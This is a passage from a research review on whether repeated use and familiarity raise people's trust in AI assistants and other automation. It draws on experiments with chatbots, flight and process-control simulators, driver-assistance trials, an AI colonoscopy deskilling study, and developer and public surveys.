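Ischen and colleagues also tested whether people who used the assistant more than usual in one week trusted it more than usual afterwards. Comparing people with their own averages removes stable differences between trusting and distrustful people. The number of conversations did not predict later trust, and trust did not predict later use. However, participants completed an average of 4.7 of the five possible conversations between questionnaires, partly because they earned a bonus for completing at least 80% of them. With so little variation in use, the test could easily have missed an effect.

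The assistant recommended a little-known brand of lemonade on the three questionnaire days, and attitudes towards the brand rose from 4.55 to 4.91. Mere exposure predicts this rise for a product, but participants' trust in the assistant did not increase over the same period, even though they encountered it far more often. Repetition may not fully explain the lemonade result, because participants whose trust in the assistant was higher than usual on day 10 liked the brand more than usual on day 15.

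When an assistant adapts to its user, the effect of familiarity is harder to isolate, because trust may grow from the better fit as well as from repeated use. *From speaking like a person to being personal* (2024), an experiment at the University of Amsterdam, followed 179 people through repeated conversations with an agent that could personalise what it said. It tracked their trust in the agent and whether they followed its recommendations, and emphasised the combined role of personalisation and repeated exposure in how these responses develop.

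### Five days of advice from a language model

Researchers at Google DeepMind separated the effects of personalisation from those of repeated use in a much larger experiment. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a language model about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the model. One had no information about the person, another received summaries of earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a long questionnaire. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and the analysis covered 992.

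Akbulut and colleagues had participants rate the model's competence after each session, but did not report a general measure of trust. The competence ratings rose by about 0.14 points per session, or 0.56 points between the first session and the fifth, and rose about equally for all three versions. Usefulness ratings rose equally fast. Participants' willingness to accept the model's advice also rose somewhat, by about 0.08 points per session. Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes mainly to repeated exposure.

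This result is the best evidence from these experiments that ratings can rise when people see few outcomes. Someone who gets advice on Tuesday about repairing a friendship is unlikely to know by Friday whether it was good. But participants could judge whether the advice sounded sensible, and some may have tried it between sessions. A competence rating is also closer to a reliability judgment than to trust. The result therefore suggests that people judged the model more favourably without much evidence of its accuracy, but it does not show that they came to trust it before they had judged its reliability.

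Participants found the model more competent as the days went by, but they did not find its responses more appropriate. Familiarity could explain this, but a cautious person's estimate of competence can also rise when quality stays steady, as it does in Guo and Yang's trust model.

If familiarity mainly affects feelings, a sense of closeness should grow more than perceived competence. *Understanding The Development of Human Trust in Social Robots* found a similar pattern when people repeatedly played a conversational card game with a robot. Their affective trust (based on feelings) rose over three measurements, while their cognitive trust (based on beliefs about the robot) stayed the same. In Akbulut's experiment, however, closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, almost exactly as fast as perceived competence.

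After the first session, people with either personalised version were less willing to take advice than those with the ordinary one. For the version based on a questionnaire, the gap was 0.39 points and shrank by about 0.05 points per session, which would leave roughly half of it by the fifth. The version with a memory had a similar initial gap even though it had no earlier conversations to draw on, so its instructions to sound personal may have been the cause.

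Akbulut and colleagues tested overreliance after the fifth session. Participants had to suggest unusual uses for a household object and were told that part of their bonus depended on the suggestions being plausible. The model offered ideas, some of them impossible. People accepted about the same number of impossible ideas whichever version they had used. Nobody took the test at the start, so the results can't establish whether five days of use made people less critical.

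The rise in competence ratings is compatible with the flat trust scores for the recipe assistant. Akbulut's experiment ended on day 5, and Ischen and colleagues took their first measurement on day 5 of theirs. Trust might rise for a few days and then level off, which both mere exposure and calibrated trust can explain. The two experiments can't establish this pattern because they used different assistants, tasks and questionnaires. Ratings can also rise or fall over a longer period, as they did in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues.

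### Five weeks with and without an assigned assistant

Neither Ischen's study nor Akbulut's had a comparison group that used the assistant less. When everyone uses an assistant every day, a rise in trust could have causes other than use. Participants may read good news about AI during the study, get used to the questionnaire, or give the answers they think the researchers want. People who score unusually low on the first day also tend to score closer to average later, even if they don't use the assistant.

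In the summer of 2024, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*) asked some participants to talk to ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day about personal matters, such as stress at work or a difficult relationship. Others carried on using AI and the internet as usual. Chandra and colleagues balanced the groups for gender, previous AI use and mental health conditions. After five weeks, 89 people with an assigned assistant and 60 ordinary users had completed the study, and about a quarter of participants had dropped out.

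To isolate the effect of the assigned use, Chandra and colleagues subtracted one group's change from the other's:

effect = change in the assigned group − change in the comparison group

People with an assigned assistant rated AI 14.9% more helpful at the end than at the start, a significant rise. Ratings from ordinary users, the comparison group, also rose by 7.2%, so the estimated effect of the assigned conversations is 7.7 percentage points, with a margin of error from −2.7 to 18.2. That range includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. Willingness to recommend AI rose slightly more among the ordinary users, by 21.8% compared with 18.6%. Without the comparison group, daily use would have seemed to explain both increases.

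Perceived empathy rose by 34.7% among people with an assigned assistant and by 8.9% among ordinary users. The empathy questionnaire includes some items on understanding and trust, but Chandra and colleagues reported only a total score, so the rise may not reflect more trust in the assistant's accuracy. Satisfaction also rose more in the assigned group, by about 11 percentage points. General attitudes to AI hardly changed in either group, and the difference between the groups in self-reported dependence hardly changed either.

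Even these comparisons have weaknesses. The ordinary users rated AI in general, while the assigned group rated one particular assistant. Many ordinary users were also using AI throughout, so the experiment compares more use with less, and emotional conversations with whatever people normally do. The assigned group started with lower ratings for helpfulness and satisfaction, which left more room for a rise. Its members also received their assistant's most expensive subscription, so they may have become more satisfied because they had a better product, not because they used it every day.

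### Exposure and good experiences

Long studies in general have trouble separating the effect of repeated use from the effect of good experiences, because sessions with an assistant are usually satisfactory. Users may also learn to ask clearer questions, which would make the assistant more reliable for them and justify a rise in trust. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to vary both how often people use an assistant and how good it is.

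| Study | Schedule | What the researchers varied | Dropout | Main result for trust or related ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolmeijer and colleagues | 3 sessions in a week | Accuracy | 20% | Trust followed accuracy, with no overall rise |
| Ischen and colleagues | 15 weekdays | Nothing between groups | 39% | Trust stayed flat from day 5 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 consecutive days | Personalisation | 10% | Competence ratings rose in every group |
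| Chandra and colleagues | 5 weeks | Amount and kind of use | 25% | Helpfulness did not rise significantly more with assigned use |

Tolmeijer and colleagues varied the assistant's quality but gave everyone the same number of sessions, while Chandra and colleagues varied the amount of use without controlling quality. A longer experiment could vary both by having some people use an assistant every weekday and others once a week, and giving half of each group a less accurate version.

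Dropout can also create an apparent rise in trust. If trust goes up by half a point for 50 users and down by half a point for another 50, the average does not change. But if 20 of the disappointed users leave, the average among the remaining 80 rises by about 0.13 points. Dropout can't plausibly explain the rise in Akbulut's experiment, because competence ratings would have stayed flat among everyone who completed the first session only if the roughly 10% missing from the analysis had lowered theirs by almost five points. Ischen's experiment lost many more people, but the users it excluded did not differ significantly from the rest in average trust.

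The longer studies gave a habit time to begin forming. On Lally and colleagues' median curve, an action done once a day gains about 19% of its eventual increase in automaticity by day 5, 47% by day 15 and 77% by day 35. But Ischen and Chandra did not ask participants how automatic it felt to use the assistant or accept its suggestions. Ischen also emailed participants an invitation to each conversation, and Chandra's participants received reminders and checks, so their regular use may have depended on the researchers. Continued use after the messages and payments stopped would be clearer evidence of habit.

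## Pilots, drivers and plant operators: studies of older automation

Pilots and plant operators have worked with automation for decades, often with the same system for years. Its failures, such as an alarm that stays silent during a fault or a car that drifts out of its lane, are easier to identify than a chatbot's. Researchers can compare what people do before and after such a failure, which is difficult when nobody notices an assistant's errors.

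Most of this research measures attention, and only some measures trust. Complacency means monitoring or checking an automated system too little. Automation bias means giving automated advice too much weight in a decision. Either can lead people to follow wrong advice (a commission error, a form of overreliance) or to miss a problem because the system did not warn them (an omission error). Neither requires a rise in trust, since someone may stop watching a system simply because she is busy.

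### Monitoring in flight simulators

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any that it missed. The routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions for some participants, either low or high, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

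After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine changed in reliability. Trust in good automation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the constant group included people whose routine performed poorly throughout. Perhaps people look less often at anything that behaves predictably, even if they expect it to fail sometimes.

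When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently at every level of reliability. Removing the steering task would not have made the automated routine less trustworthy, so their lapses probably came from having to divide their attention. The lapses also appeared within minutes, probably too soon for a habit to have formed. Similarly, an analyst might catch an error in an AI assistant's summary on a quiet morning but miss the same error before a meeting on another day, even though she trusts the assistant equally on both days.

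In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two experiments in which participants flew by hand while watching simulated aircraft displays for failures. More reliable automation led to higher trust and worse monitoring. Bailey and Scerbo also tested whether people noticed a single automation failure over three sessions, and found that monitoring got worse with experience. In the dissertation *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, Bailey (2004) found that people who reported more trust were worse at monitoring overall. Performance was poorest on the most demanding displays, and kept declining there with experience.

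We would expect this if trust reduces checking, but reliability could have affected trust and monitoring separately. A reliable system rarely fails, and rare failures are hard to spot even for someone who distrusts the system. Boredom could also explain a decline over three sessions. Because trust depended on reliability, these experiments do not show that trust grew from exposure alone.

Other researchers found that reliability had almost no effect on how people monitored automation. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people simultaneously watched several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. They detected failures about equally well on all of them, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention almost evenly. People whose trust matched each display's reliability would probably have looked more often at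 the least reliable one.

Participants in that experiment also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm puts something on the screen that users can question, which a miss does not. If the same is true of AI assistants, the analyst would be more likely to question an invented lawsuit in a summary than to notice that the assistant had left out a real one.

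### How a first failure changes trust and checking

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured how often people accept a wrong answer from a system that had been right every time before. They used the simulated spacecraft from Reichenbach's study of checking. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students diagnosed faults over five 40-minute blocks. Fourteen worked by hand throughout, while the other 42 had an automated aid for the middle three blocks. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses.

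Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 who worked by hand misdiagnosed the same fault. Even so, the aid improved accuracy overall. Students with it diagnosed almost all of the first 18 faults correctly, compared with 91% for those without it. Over all 19 faults, that comes to about 18.6 correct diagnoses per student with the aid (18 + 0.57) and 17.3 without it (0.91 × 18 + 0.93). Overreliance would outweigh this benefit only if the last fault were much more serious than the others.

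The students were still checking the aid before it failed. Across the three blocks, they opened an average of 93.5% of the readings they needed, and cut back only on readings that were useful but not essential. Difficulty affected their checking more than time did. They opened 97.6% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex ones.

Checking the readings did not always help. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it had not.

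Manzey and colleagues tested whether such students had taken in what they saw. In their second experiment, in which 88 students took part and an early failure made people check more, they stopped the session immediately after the aid's final wrong diagnosis and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings, four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed, and one knew that the readings contradicted the aid but accepted its diagnosis anyway. Of the 77 who caught the error, only four could not recall all the necessary readings.

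A count of checks can therefore overstate how carefully people check. The analyst could open every filing, glance at the right page and still forward a summary that the page contradicts.

The second experiment also showed that trust and checking can change separately. Trust fell sharply after an early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But students who had seen the early failure kept checking almost everything as their trust recovered. If checking simply followed trust, it should have declined. The failure may have led them to adopt a checking routine, which they then kept up out of habit. Or it may have permanently convinced them that the aid could be wrong, which would be a judgment about reliability rather than a habit.

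Rates of overreliance vary too much between experiments for any one of them to be applied to other systems. In this second experiment, about 20% of students who had never seen the aid fail accepted its wrong diagnosis, less than half the rate in the first experiment. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with similar tasks in which the rates were 21% and 75%.

### Whether experts behave the same way

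Most of these experiments used students, who had only a few hours to learn the task. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the wider research and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that practice alone does not remove it. They explain complacency mainly in terms of attention.

Evidence from realistic workplaces is less clear. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, note that operators sometimes rely too much on automation because it worked properly for a long time before its first failure. Their meta-analysis is part of research on a proposed trade-off in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens it when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*,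 tested for this trade-off with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator and did not find it. They varied how much the automation did, not how long people had used it, so the result is not direct evidence about habitual use, but it is a reason not to assume that trained staff will behave like students.

### Fighter pilots and a system that rarely acts

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of an F-16 fighter when the plane is about to hit the ground. A pilot may fly with the system for years without needing it. She then has a lot of exposure to it but very little evidence of how reliable it is, like someone who uses an AI assistant every day and never checks its answers.

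Lyons and colleagues (2016), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, studied test pilots to identify which of the system's qualities could increase trust in it. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, reported the first year of a field study based on interviews with F-16 pilots. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reports that researchers also sent out a large survey, and that the Air Force credited the system with its first rescue in a combat zone, of an F-16 over Syria.

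When pilots hear that the system saved an aircraft, they gain some evidence that it works, even if their own aircraft never needed saving. If pilots' trust rose after a year with the system, such stories could be the reason, and flying with it might have contributed nothing. But one rescue is weak evidence of reliability, because it shows that the system can work but not how often it would fail.

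A pilot's own experience could even make her underestimate the system's reliability. If it took over once when she was in no danger, she would have seen one error and no successes. The analyst's experience is biased in the opposite direction, because she reads her assistant's fluent summaries every morning while its errors stay hidden. Two people can therefore use equally reliable systems equally often and judge their reliability differently, because they see different kinds of outcome.

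Interviews record pilots' own explanations for why they trust the system, and those explanations may be wrong, as Merritt and colleagues' work on implicit attitudes suggests. Interviews also cannot isolate the effect of exposure. A stronger test would measure the same pilots' trust before their first flight with the system and at intervals afterwards, and record every activation and every rescue they heard about.

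### Drivers over four weeks

Partial automation in cars controls speed and steering, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, has studied how drivers' attention changes as they get used to the automation.

In Reagan and colleagues' *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), ten volunteers drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its adaptive cruise control adjusted speed and distance from the car ahead. Pilot Assist did the same and also kept the car in its lane. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they used electronic devices or took their hands off the wheel.

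At first, drivers were disengaged about equally often with and without automation, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. After a month, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement when using Pilot Assist. The change was smaller with adaptive cruise control alone. Getting used to the car or forgetting that researchers were recording them probably doesn't explain the change on its own, because either should have made drivers more careless in manual driving too.

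The newer results are less consistent. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* describes the same analysis for three more groups, of ten, ten and nine drivers. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, from September 2024, again reports signs that drivers became bolder or more complacent as they got used to the system. But drivers in the third group, who were distracted for over 30% of the time they used the system, were about as likely to do other things in the first two weeks as in the last two. Reagan could not say whether changes to the software explained the differences between the groups.

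The same IIHS report covers a second study, of 14 people who had never used Tesla's Autopilot or any similar system. IIHS concluded from the two studies that drivers quickly learn to get around the limits these systems impose. A driver who touches the wheel just often enough to prevent a warning may not be watching the road.

These findings are about attention. The instruments in the first trial recorded when drivers used automation, what else they did, where their hands were, and the car's speed and location, but these don't measure how much the drivers trusted it. They could have trusted Pilot Assist more after a month, or trusted it equally throughout and become less interested in watching it.

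The instruments also did not record whether a driver had seen the system fail. But drivers can see on every trip whether the car stays in its lane, so their growing inattention may have been a response to evidence. This evidence reveals common errors much better than rare ones. If a system makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 200, a driver has an 82% chance of seeing none in 40 trips (0.995 to the power of 40). If it does so on one trip in 2,000, the chance is 98%. A driver who makes 40 trips in a month without incident therefore still can't tell a fairly dangerous system from one that is ten times safer.

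Researchers have to measure trust and attention repeatedly to find out whether trust changes first. The AAA Foundation (2023) trained 30 people with no experience of vehicle automation on one of five cars and followed them for several weeks, using driving tests, observation on ordinary journeys and surveys. *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior*, on a study of the same design, reports that in the first session these new users paid more attention to their surroundings with partial automation than without it. By contrast, the students in Jones's experiments readily followed a chatbot from the first conversation. One difference is that a car's mistake could injure the driver, while the students lost nothing if the chatbot was wrong.

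### Colonoscopy and unaided skill

Someone who relies on a system may also lose the skill needed to notice its mistakes. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a loss among doctors at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it.

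Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The difference was six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

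The doctors may have come to wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. If this way of looking became a habit, it could persist when the AI was off, because the room, the instrument and the screen were the same. Three months is long enough for many habits to form. Researchers cannot distinguish such a habit from a loss of skill by the detection rate alone, but they could track eye movements on days without AI to see whether doctors still searched less.

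The main objection is that the study had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it. Doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument. The new patients may also have differed from earlier ones in ways that age and sex do not capture.

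One of the study's figures gives some support to this objection. With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had found before AI, although that difference could be chance. A change in patients or workload would lower detection with and without AI, but so could a loss of skill if the AI made up for only part of it.

Detection fell at all four centres, but most at the two that had started with the highest rates. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average, which could partly explain the larger falls but not the declines at the other two centres. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, so the study does not show that doctors missed more of the most worrying growths.

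Even if the fall is real, it may not mean that the doctors became worse overall. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do next. They consider this dangerous only if hospitals do not preserve doctors' ability to work without AI. In a reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

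A similar loss of skill could raise the analyst's trust slightly, because she would notice fewer errors. The colonoscopy detection rate fell by about a fifth. In the running-count model, the analyst who noticed five of 20 errors and counted the rest as successes ended with trust of 0.92. If she noticed a fifth fewer, or four errors, her trust would be 102/110, or 0.93. If she lost all ability to spot errors, it would be 0.96.

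### How far the results apply to AI assistants

An operator's automation usually does one job, whereas an assistant might summarise a filing, correct an email and write a formula within an hour. People may not apply what they learn from one kind of error to another. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 24 people trained on a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw it miss faults, while the rest were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen misses monitored the alarms more carefully afterwards, but they checked its diagnoses no more carefully and were no less likely to accept a wrong one. The analyst might start checking references after finding an invented one, but continue to trust the assistant's figures.

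Biswas and colleagues found that people's estimates of an AI's accuracy partly carry over from one task to another. Even so, a user can lower her general estimate of an assistant without thinking to check the output in front of her.

Overreliance should be more likely with AI assistants than it was in the simulators, because the assistants' errors are fluently written. Manzey's students could open a few readings that clearly contradicted the aid, yet some looked at them and missed the contradiction. An analyst checking an assistant's work has to find the relevant passage in a long filing and decide whether a smoothly written sentence misrepresents it, and no gauge or alarm prompts her to start. The students checked less completely when a check took more work, so we expect her to check less than they did.

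Model updates change an AI assistant's reliability, but they may not keep users alert the way changing reliability did in Parasuraman's experiment. Reliability in that experiment switched every ten minutes, and attentive participants could see the malfunctions that the automated routine missed. An assistant may stay equally reliable for months and then get worse at one task without any visible sign.

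*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* examines how well people notice when a decision aid becomes less reliable. It reanalyses a 2026 experiment by Tan and colleagues in which 60 people used aids that started at 75% or 90% reliability. Reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5% or 10%. People were more likely to report a failure when the drop was larger and when they had seen more trials. When the drop was small, they were less likely to report a failure if the aid had started at 90% rather than 75%.

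We would expect the opposite from someone who compared the aid's errors with its past record. Over 100 trials, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% raises the expected number of errors from ten to 15. That is 1.7 times the normal variation of about three errors (√(100 × 0.9 × 0.1)). A fall from 75% to 70% raises errors from 25 to 30, only 1.2 times the normal variation of 4.3. The first decline should therefore be easier to detect. People may have responded to the total number of errors instead of the change, or expected less trouble from an aid that began well. At five summaries a day, the analyst would need four working weeks to see 100 outcomes even if she checked every one, and another update might arrive before then.

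Newer assistants may also make fewer errors, and Bailey and Scerbo's results suggest that this would make people worse at catching those that remain. Users could still be better off. If an assistant improves from 80% to 95% reliability, errors in 600 summaries fall from 120 to 30. If the analyst caught half of the errors before and catches only a fifth afterward, the number she misses falls from 60 to 24. She might not be better off if the remaining errors were more serious, for example because the assistant now fails mainly on long filings that describe unusual debts.

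## Surveys and panels of AI users

In a simulator, people use whatever automation the experimenter provides, whereas most users of AI assistants decide for themselves how often to use them. Surveys cover far more of these users than any experiment. In a one-time survey, researchers question a group of people once. In a repeated survey, they ask new people similar questions every month or year. In a panel, they return to the same people, so only a panel can show how individuals change.

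### Heavier and lighter users

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveyed more than 30,000 people in 2026 and found that 71% of daily AI users viewed AI at least somewhat positively, compared with 62% of all respondents (*The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, 2026). The 62% includes the daily users, so the gap between them and everyone else is wider than nine points. If daily users made up 60% of the sample, for example, 48.5% of the others would have had a positive view ((62 − 0.6 × 71) / 0.4).

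*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) measured trust in AI directly, rather than positive views of it. The survey covered 12,933 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, with about 1,000 new people in each of 12 months. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that AI would produce accurate output, have a positive effect on most people and be safe to use. People at the top of the scale for AI use scored 1.54 points higher on trust than people at the bottom, after adjustment for age, gender, ethnicity and survey month. AI use was the strongest predictor of trust in the analysis.

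Cheng and colleagues say they measured how often people used AI, but they describe asking which of eight AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Midjourney and Gemini, people had heard of or used. Someone who had tried six tools once could therefore score higher than someone who had used one assistant every morning for six months. The measure reflects general familiarity with AI more than exposure to one system. Together, AI use and demographic differences accounted for only 12% of the variation in trust.

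### Why heavier users might trust AI more

Use may raise trust, as the mere-exposure account predicts, or trust may raise use, because people who expect good answers ask more questions. Suppose 50 programmers have a trust score of 4, another 50 have a score of 2, and these scores never change. If 40 of the trusting programmers use an assistant daily and only 15 of the others do, daily users average 3.45 and the rest average 2.44. The gap is about one point, although using the assistant has not changed anyone's trust.

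A third factor may also raise both use and trust. An assistant may write better code in a popular programming language than in an obscure one, so programmers who work in the popular language would have good reason to use and trust the assistant more. The gap in trust between heavy and light users would then reflect calibrated trust. General enthusiasm for technology could produce the same gap even if the assistant were equally reliable for both groups.

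A survey can rule out some of these causes if each person answers about several tasks. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) describes such a design, with 45 scenarios, such as finding a recipe or interpreting symptoms, drawn from nine areas of life. Each person judged one randomly chosen scenario from each area. General enthusiasm for AI cannot explain why someone would let it book a trip but not interpret her symptoms, because her enthusiasm is the same in both cases. But she gives all nine answers on the same occasion, so they can't show whether she used AI before she trusted it.

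### Familiarity with AI and familiarity with the task

Familiarity can also make people less willing to hand a task over to AI. Horowitz and colleagues, in *Adopting AI* (2023), analysed surveys of American adults' support for self-driving vehicles and autonomous surgery, weapons and cyber defence. The surveys covered 1,000 people in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. People who knew more about AI and similar technologies were more supportive of every application except weapons.

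But people were less supportive when the technology applied directly to their own lives, especially if it would take over something they were used to doing themselves. People who had used ride-sharing apps were more positive about self-driving cars. Horowitz and colleagues suggest this is because passengers have already handed the driving to someone else and need only decide whether to trust a different driver, while people who always drive themselves must also give up control.

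By the same reasoning, a fund manager who has always had analysts summarise company filings may accept an AI assistant more readily than the analyst who used to read them. The manager is already used to delegating, so accepting the assistant would not require any experience with it. The analyst may be reluctant because she prefers to keep control, or because she knows the work well enough to notice what the assistant gets wrong.

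These results concern support for a technology, which can differ from trust in a system one is using. They also come from comparing different people, and those who use ride-sharing apps may differ from other drivers in many ways. Still, familiarity with AI and familiarity with the task had opposite relationships with support, so a survey question about "familiarity" is hard to interpret.

### Developers' use and approval over four years

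For two years, programmers' trust in AI fell as more of them started using it, the opposite of what we would expect if use raised trust. The share who used AI tools in their work comes from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The shares who viewed the tools favourably and who trusted their accuracy come from Tech.co's *Developers Are Using AI More… But Trusting It Less*, except the 2026 favourability figure, which comes from Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026).

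| Year | Used AI tools | Viewed AI tools favourably | Trusted their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 77% | – |
| 2024 | 62% | 72% | 43% |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% | 33% |
| 2026 | different question | 62% | different question |

Between 2024 and 2025, the share of people using AI rose by 17 points, while approval of it fell by 12 points. In the earlier example, in which 60% of the sample used AI daily, daily users were about 22 points more likely than others to view it favourably. If use had caused that whole gap, the rise in users should have raised approval by almost four points. The comparison is rough because it uses a gap from 2026 and treats all users as daily users, but it suggests that most of the difference between heavy and light users has some other cause.

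Programmers often find out whether an assistant was right, because code fails or produces the wrong result. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that developers complained of AI output that looked plausible and ran but wasted their time. The calibrated-trust account predicts that if many of them began with too much trust, their trust should fall with experience. The fall in trust in these surveys fits that prediction, although the tools were also improving in those years, which should have raised trust.

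Average trust can also fall because different people are answering. Suppose 44 of every 100 programmers use AI and rate their trust at 4. Another 35, who are more cautious, then start using it and rate their trust at 3. The average among users falls from 4 to 3.56, even though no one has changed their mind. This can happen only if the survey asks users alone, because an average over all programmers would have included the cautious ones from the start. But Our World in Data cautions that Stack Overflow's survey respondents are not a random sample, since frequent visitors to the website are more likely to see the survey. The average could therefore also change because the website's audience changes.

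Approval stopped falling in 2026. The increase from 60% to 62% is too small to mean much in a sample of this kind, but it ended the decline. Stack Overflow also reports a far larger rise in trust, from 31% in 2025 (slightly below Tech.co's figure) to 87% in 2026. Most of that rise may come from a new question, which asked people to choose the circumstances in which they trust AI output:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
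|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone who trusts AI output under any of these conditions. Someone who trusts it only for low-risk tasks might well have said in 2025 that she distrusted its accuracy. By Lee and See's definition, the largest group has hardly expressed trust at all, because users face little uncertainty about output they can easily verify. Only 22.9% said they trusted AI for many tasks, whether or not those included important decisions.

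Stack Overflow's new question gives some evidence that programmers' trust depends on the task. Of those who develop with AI, 67% use it to write code in areas they know well, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. They tend to use AI where they can judge the result and where a mistake does less damage. This is a sensible way to rely on a system of uncertain reliability, and familiarity alone would not explain it.

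In 2026, 16% of respondents said they were visiting the website more to check the source of an AI answer, a smaller share than in the previous year. The drop may mean that respondents had become less careful, but they may also have checked answers by running the code or following links that the AI supplied.

### The American public

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 70% of Americans considered themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. But the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%.

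The change was largest among adults under 30. The share of them who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year, and the share with at least some trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20%. Gallup notes that other research also found young adults becoming more negative towards AI even though they had adopted it.

These figures are weak evidence about trust in assistants, because the analyst could trust her assistant's summaries and still expect companies to use AI to cut jobs. In the same survey, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Between 2023 and 2026, people also became less likely to say AI performs worse than humans at tasks such as driving or giving medical advice. People can thus come to think more highly of AI's abilities while worrying more about its effects.

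The starting year also matters. Trust in businesses' use of AI improved for two years before it fell, and it was still somewhat higher in 2026 than in 2023. Cheng and colleagues collected their data during the period of improvement, and they also found that trust rose, by 0.16 points on the five-point scale. Their analysis adjusted for reported use, so wider adoption does not explain the rise unless their measure missed much of the growth in use.

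Cheng and colleagues also asked participants to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and used language models to score the answers. Participants increasingly compared AI to a friend or a teacher, and less often to a computer or a search engine. The answers' warmth score rose by 41% and the share that treated AI as human-like rose by 34%, but the competence score fell by 8%.

Mere exposure would produce roughly this pattern of warmer feelings without a higher opinion of AI's abilities. But the competence score depends on the words people chose to describe AI, and "computer" counts as more competent than "friend". Someone who switched from calling AI a computer to calling it a friend would lower the score even if she thought its answers were as accurate as before. The share of white participants also fell, from 74% in the first month to 61% in April 2024, and participants who were not white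 gave warmer answers on average. That could explain part of the rise in warmth, though not the rise in trust, which Cheng and colleagues adjusted for ethnicity.

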